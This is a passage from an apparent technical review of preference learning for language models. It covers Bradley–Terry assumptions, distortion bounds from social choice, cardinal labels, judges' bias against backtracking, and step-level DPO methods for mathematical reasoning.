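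The opposite can happen with proofs, where a serious flaw may be hard to spot. If many judges miss the flaw in B's argument and only 60% prefer A, the model's estimate of the gap is 0.4 points instead of 2.

### When the noise model is wrong

Kallus (2025) proves in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that comparisons can determine the relative sizes of score differences even when the curve that converts those differences into preference probabilities is unknown, so it need not be the Bradley–Terry curve. This requires that the same curve apply to every pair and that the data contain a rich enough variety of pairs.

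Suppose judges prefer one response to a second as often as they prefer the second to a third. If the same curve relates preference rate to the gap in marks for both pairs, and it always rises with the gap, then the two gaps are equal. The second response's mark is therefore halfway between the other two, whatever the curve's shape. Many such relations determine all the gaps up to a common scale. The scale doesn't affect the choice between B and the gamble, because doubling every mark doubles both averages.

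Using the wrong curve can still worsen results. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, Kallus found that DPO worked well when the Bradley–Terry curve was correct, but did worse as the true curve moved further from it. A method that estimates the curve during training did best throughout.

The assumption that all pairs share one curve matters more. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models judges whose attention varies from pair to pair:

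$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)} = b + a\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The attention $a$ describes how well the judges notice the difference that matters. The default $b$ is a pull toward one response for other reasons, such as its format or position. Comparisons reveal only the left side of the equation. A 60% preference could come from a gap of 0.4 with $a = 1$ or a gap of 2 with $a = 0.2$. Xing proves that any set of scores fits the data if $a$ and $b$ can vary freely, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

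Low attention also makes it harder to learn which response is better. When preferences are weak, halving the attention roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed.

Variation in judges' attention can reverse the fitted ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. One of Xing's examples has three responses, here called X, Y and Z, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. The judges easily see why Y is better than Z but barely notice X's advantages.

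| Comparison | True gap | Preference for the better response |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1 | 60% |
| X over Z | 2 | 60% |
| Y over Z | 1 | 88% |

With equal numbers of judgments for each pair, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. Y ranks first even though most judges prefer X to Y, because no set of scores can match all three percentages and the fit has to compromise. The percentages for X over Y and Y over Z imply gaps of 0.4 and 2, which would put X 2.4 above Z, but the percentage for X over Z implies a gap of only 0.4.

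*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this compromise exactly. The fit finds the scores whose predicted percentages are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. It weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If judges compared X with Y twice as often as the other pairs, the same percentages would put X first. The learned sizes, and sometimes the order, therefore depend on which comparisons someone chose to collect.

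More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial comparisons that broke the Bradley–Terry assumption and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to as many as 131,072 of them. The scores approached the predicted compromise, but the model's preference probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average. When the comparisons satisfied the assumption, the average error was 2.8 points.

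Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting pairs that guarantees that the Bradley–Terry model fits. For each prompt, one source supplies the winning response and another independently supplies the losing one. The fitted score of a response $y$ is then

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

up to a constant, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce $y$. If the winners come from a strong model and the losers from a weak one, the score measures how much more likely the strong model is to write that response. This number needn't be proportional to the quality of the response or to the marks a proof would earn.

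If the winner is made by editing the loser, this independence no longer holds, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong. Repairing the faulty step of a failed proof would produce such a pair. Readers can see clearly where the two proofs differ, but the fitted score gap may still measure the repair's value poorly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a case in which a Bradley–Terry model reverses the average difference between two groups of responses. Two responses have a certain trait and two don't. The average log-odds of the preferences, which equal score gaps under the model, favor the trait. But the fitted scores are lower on average for the responses with the trait. The result depends heavily on one pair, in which judges prefer the response with the trait 98% of the time. In the other three pairings between the groups, they usually prefer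 the response without it.

To see whether such inconsistencies occur in real data, Xing examined 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was inconsistent with any single score per model, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.008$), but the Bradley–Terry scores still fit closely. The votes come from many people and prompts, and combining them can create inconsistencies even if each person judges consistently.

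A close fit doesn't prove that the scores measure quality. If judges consistently favor concise answers or a familiar format, the scores can represent that preference perfectly. The test can detect only distortions that vary inconsistently from pair to pair.

Other measurements, such as response time, can provide some of the information about size that choices lack. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The effect of the difference on choices varied sixfold from person to person, so even on this task one noise curve didn't fit everyone. Judging angles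 is much simpler than judging proofs, where a long response time may only mean that the proof is long.

### Asking how much better a response is

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should ask people directly for the size of each improvement. They first prove that no algorithm can always choose a developer's favorite model from data that show only which of two responses to a prompt is better. The proof assumes that the developer's preferences are consistent enough for a model's value to equal the sum, over all prompts, of the average value of its responses.

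The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers agree about which responses are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both, and one developer gets the model that is worse on the prompt they care about more.

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other gives slightly better responses to two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favors the second model by two to one, although the first model's improvement is worth far more. The same could happen in training on proofs if completing a missing argument and tidying the notation each counted as one win.

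The theorem matters only if the policy can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether such trade-offs occur by following 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons was higher than at the start. Some of these increases may reflect mislabeled pairs or poor generalization. The theorem shows only that a wrong choice is possible, while Zhao and colleagues bound how much such a choice can reduce performance.

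To measure how much better one response is than another, Whitfill and Slocum used *willingness to pay*, a standard method in economics. They asked labelers for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. An improvement worth $5 should then matter as much as five improvements worth $1, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1. Some labelers instead stated amounts relative to a reference improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

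If a labeler would pay $m$ for the better response, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - m\big)^2\big]$$

The terms $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ mean the same as in DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, even if one response is only slightly better than the other. The new method, CDPO (cardinal DPO), targets a gap of a particular size and penalizes a larger one. A version that first trains a reward model always finds the developer's favorite model if the dollar amounts for every pair are accurate and a dollar is worth the same to the developer in every case.

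Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. CDPO's squared error in predicting the amounts on held-out pairs was 56% lower than DPO's. This shows that the amounts contain information a model can learn, but the comparison favors CDPO, which was trained on such amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. That evidence is weaker because the model's assumption is about the noise in judgments of each pair, not about how the sizes of improvements vary across pairs.

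Whitfill and Slocum then compared the two methods in three experiments. The first directly tested whether each method favored the model that labelers preferred. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge each prompt and then choose between the models overall. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (These figures total more than 100% because either choice counted as right when labelers had no preference.) The researchers had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so CDPO's advantage may be somewhat overstated.

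In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the human labelers. It gave CDPO the exact score differences and DPO only the order. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter model. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This test especially favored CDPO because its labels had no noise, and DPO's comparisons had none of the errors that could have indicated the size of the differences.

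The third experiment used the human data, with these results:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on improvements that people valued highly and worse on improvements in style, as the argument predicts. But both methods were close to chance on unweighted comparisons. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. When $\beta$ was 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. When it was 0.25, both ranked 34% correctly. On three benchmarks with objective answers, the methods differed by less than half a percentage point.

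All the human data came from chat conversations, so these experiments don't show whether willingness to pay would help a model learn to write proofs. The amounts were also hypothetical, and labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. For proofs, marking schemes already provide a more natural measure of how much a mistake matters. The amount a labeler would pay to replace one complete response with another also doesn't show which steps made the difference. If a labeler would pay $2 to replace B with A, that shows how much B's mistake matters, but not that it is in the periodicity argument.

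## Why preferences can select against careful reasoning

A model that checks its work and redoes doubtful steps writes longer answers than one that goes straight to the result. On an easy question the checking only adds length, but on a hard one it can determine whether the answer is right. Careful reasoning may therefore lose many comparisons with direct answers by a little and win a few by a lot. Zhao and colleagues argue that training on preferences tends to suppress careful reasoning because a comparison shows only which response is better, not by how much.

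### Choosing among existing strategies

Zhao and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of *strategies*, such as answering directly or double-checking every line. In their view, post-training changes only which strategy the model applies to which prompt. They cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example works well, that imitating flawed reasoning still helps, and that base models already show reasoning behaviors. This view doesn't fit every case, since Sun and colleagues trained a model to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before. But a model that gains a new strategy still has to learn when to use it, so the argument doesn't depend heavily on the collection being fixed.

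The model maps each query to an internal representation, then picks a strategy based on that representation, possibly at random. It therefore treats queries with the same representation the same way. In the simplest case, all queries have the same representation, so training can only choose one strategy for all of them.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this case with three queries and three strategies. The table fills in their example with specific values. (Strategies A, B and C have nothing to do with the olympiad attempts.)

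| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

C is the best choice overall, although it isn't the best on any single query. To see what comparisons would select, we can treat the queries as voters and the strategies as candidates. Under a voting rule called the *Borda count*, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. A gets 2 points each from queries 1 and 2 and none from query 3, so it wins with 4 points. A majority vote would also elect A, which beats each of the others on two of the three queries.

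The comparisons can't reveal the mistake, because they would come out the same if C were worth only 0.1 on query 3, which would make A the right choice. The example also depends on the model being unable to recognize query 3. If it could, it would use A on the first two queries and B on the third, for a total of 3, and comparisons alone would be enough to find that solution.

### Why preference training resembles a vote

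Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) link RLHF to the Borda count with a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who made the judgment. If the data cover all pairs of options equally, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by the average share of comparisons they win, which is the Borda ranking.

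In the three-query example, the hidden context is the query. Real reward models read the query, but C still doesn't get the highest total score when the comparisons are error-free. With a standard penalty on large scores, the fitted scores for query 1 are evenly spaced, for example +1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B, because the comparisons don't show that C is almost as good as A. Over the three queries, the scores add up to +1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B, so a policy that has to use one strategy throughout gets the highest reward from A.

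Numerical scores avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to scores by least squares recovers each option's average value despite hidden context. They also prove that no method can always recover even the order of these averages from comparisons alone. Comparisons still give the right order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

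Preference training can also favor steady options. In one of their simulations, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number, while a higher one is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The option 1 is worth 1 on average but wins only about 55% of its comparisons. The option 0.79 wins about 89%, so preference training favors it despite its lower average. In the three-query example, C loses because its defeats are frequent but narrow and its one victory over A is large, not because it is steady.

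### How large the loss can be

*Distortion* is the value of the best model that training could have produced, divided by the value of the model it did produce. In the three-query example it is 2.3/2, or 1.15. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be much larger. For any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any training algorithm, there are values for which unlimited, error-free comparisons still lead to

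$$\text{distortion} \;\ge\; \Omega(\sqrt{m})$$

Here $\Omega$ means that the distortion grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. The result requires far more queries than strategies or internal representations, and it holds even if the strategies' values on each query must add up to 1.

A simplified version of the proof has 100 strategies and a model that can't tell queries apart. Divide the queries into ten equal groups, and rank strategy 1 first in group 1, strategy 2 first in group 2, and so on, with the other strategies following in a fixed order. Whatever the algorithm does, the trained model must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that is strategy 7. The comparisons are consistent with a case where strategy 7 is worth almost 1 on group 7, every other strategy is worth almost nothing there, and all strategies are worth about 0.01 on the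 other groups. Always using strategy 7 would then give an average value of 0.109, while the trained model would average at most 0.019, a distortion of 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the distortion would be about 51.

This is a worst case, and some algorithms guarantee a loss no worse than that order. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) notes that in an ordinary election with normalized values, a known voting rule always keeps distortion within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{m}$. The paper also finds that, for a common family of randomized voting rules, exact losses with few candidates are significantly smaller than the general formulas suggest.

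Their method for finding the worst case also shows why an algorithm might reasonably choose A in the three-query example. They prove that it's enough to consider voters who value their top few candidates equally and the rest at zero. If the values on each query add up to 1, the distortion is at most 2.5 for A and at most 7 for B. It is unbounded for C, because a strategy that always comes second could be worth nothing.

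### Noisy judges

Zhao and colleagues also prove a stronger bound for a particular kind of noise. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the ratio of the two values:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1 + u_2}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the two responses. Distortion can then grow in proportion to $m$. A response worth 1 beats one worth 0.01 as often as a response worth 0.001 beats one worth 0.00001, so we can't tell from the comparisons which queries matter most. The bound is higher than the one for error-free judges because the values on a query no longer have to add up to 1. Without such a restriction, choosing a candidate at random limits the loss to a factor of order $m$, as *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out, so in the worst case these comparisons may be little better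 than no data.

The usual logistic noise, which depends on the difference between the values, gives a very different result. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied users who disagree about the value of each response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user prefers a response worth $u_1$ to one worth $u_2$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_1-u_2))$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$, but this limit doesn't grow with the number of possible responses. At $\beta = 5$, where users recognize the largest possible difference 99.3% of the time, the limit is about 2.5.

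Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average, achieves this limit. RLHF and DPO can do worse, with a distortion of at least about $\beta$. If the policy must also stay close to a reference policy, as it usually must, their distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

The same noise can put C ahead if we treat the three queries as users. At $\beta = 5$, C beats A in 38% of comparisons on queries 1 and 2 and 92% on query 3, or 56% overall, and has the highest Borda score. C keeps its lead until judges notice A's small advantage on the first two queries about 75% of the time. Zhao and colleagues doubt that errors are this informative for reasoning, and judges can easily notice that one answer is longer.

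### Typical cases and telling queries apart

A worst-case bound doesn't show how much preference training usually loses. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) studies elections in which the voters' values are random. If the values are spread evenly over a range, even choosing a candidate at random loses at most a factor of 2. But if nearly every value is 0 and a few are 1, every voting rule loses a factor of order $m$ even on average, because the rankings mostly list worthless candidates in arbitrary order. Very hard problems, on which almost every strategy fails, may resemble this case. Part of this loss comes from forcing voters to rank equally worthless candidates. If they could declare ties, their rankings would show which candidates were worth 1.

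The loss also depends on how well the model can distinguish queries. Zhao and colleagues' general bound is proportional to

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m},\ \frac{|Q|}{\sqrt{|Q|\,(\log|\Phi| + |Z|)} + |Z|}\right\}$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of queries, $|Z|$ the number of internal representations, and $|\Phi|$ the number of ways the model could learn to map queries to representations. Take 100 strategies and a million queries, and ignore $\log|\Phi|$ and the constants. With 1,000 representations the second term is 31, so the bound is $\sqrt{m}$, or 10. With 100,000 representations it drops to 2.4. With as many representations as queries it falls below 1, which guarantees no loss at all.

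The theorem's relevance to language models depends on whether a model can tell which queries need a different strategy, not just on whether it can distinguish prompts, which it almost always can. A model may recognize a geometry problem without knowing whether its own solution will contain a mistake. It can also backtrack halfway through a solution after seeing something suspicious, whereas in the theorem, the model chooses a strategy from the query alone.

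### Adding a few scores

Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a small number of numerical scores to the comparisons. They rely on a result by Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, for elections in which the organizer has every voter's ranking and can also ask what particular candidates are worth to a voter. Roughly, the method works as follows:

1. It asks for the value of the voter's favorite candidate.
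2. It searches the ranking for the last candidate worth at least half as much, then the last one worth at least a quarter as much, and so on. Since the ranking is already in order, each search needs only about $\log_2 m$ scores.
3. It treats all the candidates between two of these cutoffs as equally valuable, adds up the estimates from all voters, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

About $\log m$ cutoffs are enough to keep the distortion below a constant, however many candidates there are, so the number of scores needed is proportional to $(\log m)^2$. If each score is only within a fixed factor of the true value, the guarantee still holds with a larger constant.

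The method needs $(\log m)^2$ scores per voter, or per query in Zhao and colleagues' analogy, so the saving is smaller than their description of the scored data as minimal suggests. Ignoring constants, that is about 44 scores per query for 100 strategies and about 400 for a million. The method also elects a single winner, while Zhao and colleagues' model can assign different strategies to different queries. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that a constant worst-case guarantee needs at least on the order of $\log m$ scores per voter, and the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that this many would be enough.

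Fewer scores can be enough in easier cases. When all values are random and either 0 or 1, Caragiannis and Fehrs need only one score per voter to keep the average loss bounded. In the three-query example, if developers know that the best response to each query is worth 1 and the worst 0, scoring C once on each query shows that C has the highest total.

### Backtracking as the strategy that loses

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, or going back to recheck or redo a step, is a real example of a strategy like C. It makes every answer longer but sometimes corrects one that would have been wrong. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, to examine DeepSeek-R1's backtracking on ten reasoning problems. Most of it corrected nothing. DeepSeek-R1 rechecked steps that were right or abandoned approaches that were working, which suggests that it had learned to backtrack often rather than to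 identify when backtracking was needed.

Another experiment tested whether reasoning models cope better with errors in their own text. On 25 questions, Zhao and colleagues inserted the word "not" after every 100 tokens that a model wrote. The accuracy of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model fell from 40% to 28%, while a reasoning model of the same size stayed at 56%. When the researchers instead deleted five characters at the same intervals, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 24% and the reasoning model's to 48%. The reasoning model lost less accuracy in both tests, but the experiment doesn't show that backtracking was the reason.

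Zhao and colleagues tested whether preferences penalize backtracking, using 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question, at a high temperature to make them more varied. The researchers discarded the wrong answers and paired correct answers that backtracked with correct answers that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro then stood in for a human annotator and chose the better answer in each pair.

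The judge got either detailed instructions, modeled on those for human annotators in earlier RLHF work, or a short instruction to pick the better solution. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer without backtracking.

| Comparison | Instructions | MATH | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct answer against longest backtracking answer | Detailed | 78% | 52% |
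| Shortest direct answer against longest backtracking answer | Short | 94% | 70% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | Detailed | 72% | 56% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | Short | 78% | 70% |
| With a reasoning model as the judge | Detailed | 72% | 74% |
| With a reasoning model as the judge | Short | 78% | 78% |

The judges preferred direct answers in every row, even when the comparison used the shortest answer of each kind. But some of the differences are small, and not every question produced a suitable pair. The LiveBench percentages fit a total of 27 pairs. If so, the 52% in the first row means 14 pairs against 11, with two undecided, which could easily be chance. Under the detailed instructions, the judge also had to mark down long or rambling answers, which may explain part of the preference. No published study appears to have repeated the test with human annotators.

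A more basic limitation is that both answers in every pair were correct, so preferring the shorter one is reasonable, just as A really is slightly better than C on queries 1 and 2. The test leaves out cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it measures the downside of backtracking but not its benefit.

Suppose direct answers are right 60% of the time and backtracking answers 70%, independently of each other. Judges always prefer a right answer to a wrong one. When both are right or both are wrong, they choose the direct answer 72% of the time, as on MATH with the shortest answers and detailed instructions. Backtracking then wins only 43% of comparisons despite being more accurate, and it would have to be right 85% of the time to win half. With the corresponding LiveBench figure of 56%, it would need to be right only 66% of the time. Whether preferences suppress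 backtracking therefore depends heavily on how strongly judges favor brevity when both answers are right or both are wrong.

### Labels that don't penalize backtracking

The bias disappears if labels depend only on correctness. In the same calculation, the backtracking answer is right and the direct answer wrong in 28% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 18%. If developers discard the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, backtracking wins 61% of the rest. Developers can therefore avoid the bias and still use pairwise comparisons if they pair correct answers with incorrect ones.

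For tasks without a clear right answer, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. This works in the three-query example, where giving A and C half a point each for ties on queries 1 and 2 changes the Borda scores to 4 for C, 3 for A and 2 for B. But the instruction also hides small improvements that may be worth learning, and Zhao and colleagues expect it to work only where a coarse idea of success is enough.

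Developers who already know that backtracking helps can also tell annotators to reward it. Or they can show annotators only the final answer, which keeps them from penalizing the reasoning before it. That doesn't help when the caution appears in the answer itself, for example when a research report includes a page of checks on a source that turns out to be reliable. Zhao and colleagues had tasks like research reports and trip plans in mind, because these have many degrees of success and no automatic check that could replace human judgment.

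## Comparisons that carry partial credit

Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones prevents a preference for brevity from affecting the labels, but each label still covers a whole solution. Developers can get more information from a comparison by pairing texts that differ in a single step, or by recording how large the difference is.

### How DPO treats each step

The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so DPO's update has one term per step. For each pair, it moves the parameters in the direction

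$$\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k}^w) \;-\; \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k}^l)$$

where $s_k^w$ is step $k$ of the preferred solution and $s_k^l$ is step $k$ of the rejected one. As Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, point out, steps that both solutions share contribute nothing to the comparison. If olympiad attempts A and B open with the same two steps, word for word, those terms cancel. The update then compares only A's periodicity argument with B's, so the pair locates the mistake.

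When DPO compares two solutions, only the opening text they share cancels out in its loss. Solutions that a model samples separately rarely share more than their first few words, so DPO penalizes the sound steps in the rejected solution along with the failed one. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) note in *Step-DPO* that the first error in a wrong solution often comes midway, which means many sound steps can precede it.

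Steps after the error can also be worth keeping. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, show a solution that adds 0.04 instead of subtracting it. They argue that making the steps after such an error less probable can damage the model's coherence, since those steps may still be logical.

### When the preferred solution becomes less probable

DPO's loss depends only on $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$, the change in the preferred solution's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's, so it can fall while both solutions become less probable. If the preferred solution's log-probability drops by 5 and the rejected one's drops by 25, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred solution.

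Pal and colleagues analyzed this problem in 2024 and found it most serious when the two texts differ little. Suppose two solutions differ in one number and then continue with the same words. The model might give the next word a probability of 0.9 after the correct number and 0.6 after the wrong one. An update pushes a word harder the further its probability is from 1, so the upward push in the correct solution is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push in the wrong one to 0.4. Because the contexts are nearly identical, largely the same parameters produce both predictions, and the stronger downward push makes the word less probable in both solutions.

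Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred solution becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w))\big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the changes in the example would raise the loss from 0.69 to 0.97, so training would no longer favor them. When Hwang and colleagues built pairs of whole solutions, they took the simpler precaution of matching each correct solution with the incorrect one that differed from it most.

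*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones, even when the two responses are dissimilar. The survey adds that this makes DPO sensitive to the quality of the model it starts from.

### Large gains from right-or-wrong pairs

DPO on whole solutions can still work well with a small change to the loss. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on about 7,500 grade-school problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and every pair matched a solution with a correct final answer against one with a wrong answer. If none of the 30 was correct, they used the dataset's own solution. They trained on up to 60,000 pairs, then repeated the process with new solutions from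 the improved model.

One variant of DPO adds the average negative log-probability per token of the preferred solution to the loss. This term trains the policy to make that solution more probable in absolute terms. It also reinforces a correct opening that both solutions share, which DPO alone leaves unchanged.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitating the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
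| Imitating the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% |
| The same, two rounds | 78.0% |
| The same, four rounds | 81.6% |

During training, the preferred solutions became less probable under plain DPO but more probable with the added term. Imitation raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, so training also needed examples of solutions to avoid. New solutions helped more than additional pairs, since doubling the number of pairs in the first round brought accuracy only to 74.8%.

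These pairs carry no partial credit. They record the same information as a binary reward, yet training on them raised accuracy by 26 points, so a weak result from plain DPO doesn't show that whole-solution comparisons can't teach reasoning. However, the problems were short, and the model solved over half of them before training. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

The added term made results worse in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), where preferred and rejected solutions both became more probable. The paper concludes that the term is useful mainly when the starting model hasn't yet learned enough from imitation. That may explain why it helped Pang and colleagues, who started from a general chat model.

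### Pairs that split at the first error

Step-DPO makes the useful cancellation happen by design. Lai and colleagues build each pair in three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers, and they keep the wrong solutions.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model continues several times from the correct opening. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred step.

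A correct answer can follow from a flawed step, so a person or GPT-4 may also need to check the preferred step. The loss is the same as DPO's, but the prompt is the problem plus the correct opening. The preferred and rejected texts each end after one step, so the pair contains no later steps to penalize.

With 5,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 61.7% to 64.1%, compared with 62.5% for DPO. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.8% to 55.8%, compared with 55.0% for DPO. The 0.8-point difference between the methods on the smaller model could be chance, even on a test of 5,000 problems. That model gained only 0.3 points when GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble learning steps it would almost never write itself.

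Hwang and colleagues tested which parts of each solution to include in a preference pair. Their method treats a step as the first error if none of four continuations from it reaches the right answer. It then pairs that step alone, as the rejected text, with a full correct continuation from the steps before it, as the preferred text. The table compares this with other ways of building pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model.

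| Preferred text | Rejected text | Grade-school problems | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| One correct step | First wrong step | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First wrong step and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First wrong step only | 78.5% | 37.7% |

The last two rows differ only in whether DPO also penalizes the steps after the error. Leaving those steps unpenalized gained 2.6 points on the grade-school problems and 0.9 on MATH, which supports the argument about logical steps after an error. The second row, which is closest to Step-DPO, is only slightly better than pairs of whole solutions. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining a long correct text with a narrowly chosen mistake.

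### Weighting every step

*Full-Step-DPO* instead keeps whole solutions and gives each step its own weight in the update. If a PRM scores step $i$ at $r_i$, the weights are

$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

for the preferred and the rejected solution. High-scoring steps in the preferred solution get the strongest upward push, and low-scoring steps in the rejected one get the strongest downward push. The PRM learns from final answers alone, because every step of a training solution gets the verdict on the whole solution as its label.

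In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.5, which makes the weights surprisingly even. If the PRM gives B's steps scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, so the update still pushes down the probability of both sound steps. For scores between 0 and 1, no step's weight can be more than 1.65 times that of another step in the same solution.

The table gives accuracy on MATH for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

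| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Full-Step-DPO did best on every model, beating Step-DPO by 0.3 to 3.2 points. DPO's collapse on the last model is harder to interpret, because Lai and colleagues trained the same model with DPO and saw a small gain. One possible reason for the difference is $\beta$, which was 0.05 in *Full-Step-DPO* and 0.4 in Lai and colleagues' main experiments with models of this size. A lower $\beta$ lets the policy drift further from its starting point.

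Such even weights are also unlikely to explain the whole gap between 20.0% and 55.4%. The weights in each solution add up to 1, whereas DPO gives every step a weight of 1, so Full-Step-DPO makes much smaller updates on long solutions. Those smaller updates may have prevented the collapse, whatever the PRM contributed.

### Step pairs for retrieval

Step comparisons can also cover qualities that a check on the final answer misses. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A poor search can still lead to the right answer by luck, so their process reward model (PRM) checks whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. The PRM generates a written explanation before giving a score of 1 or 0.

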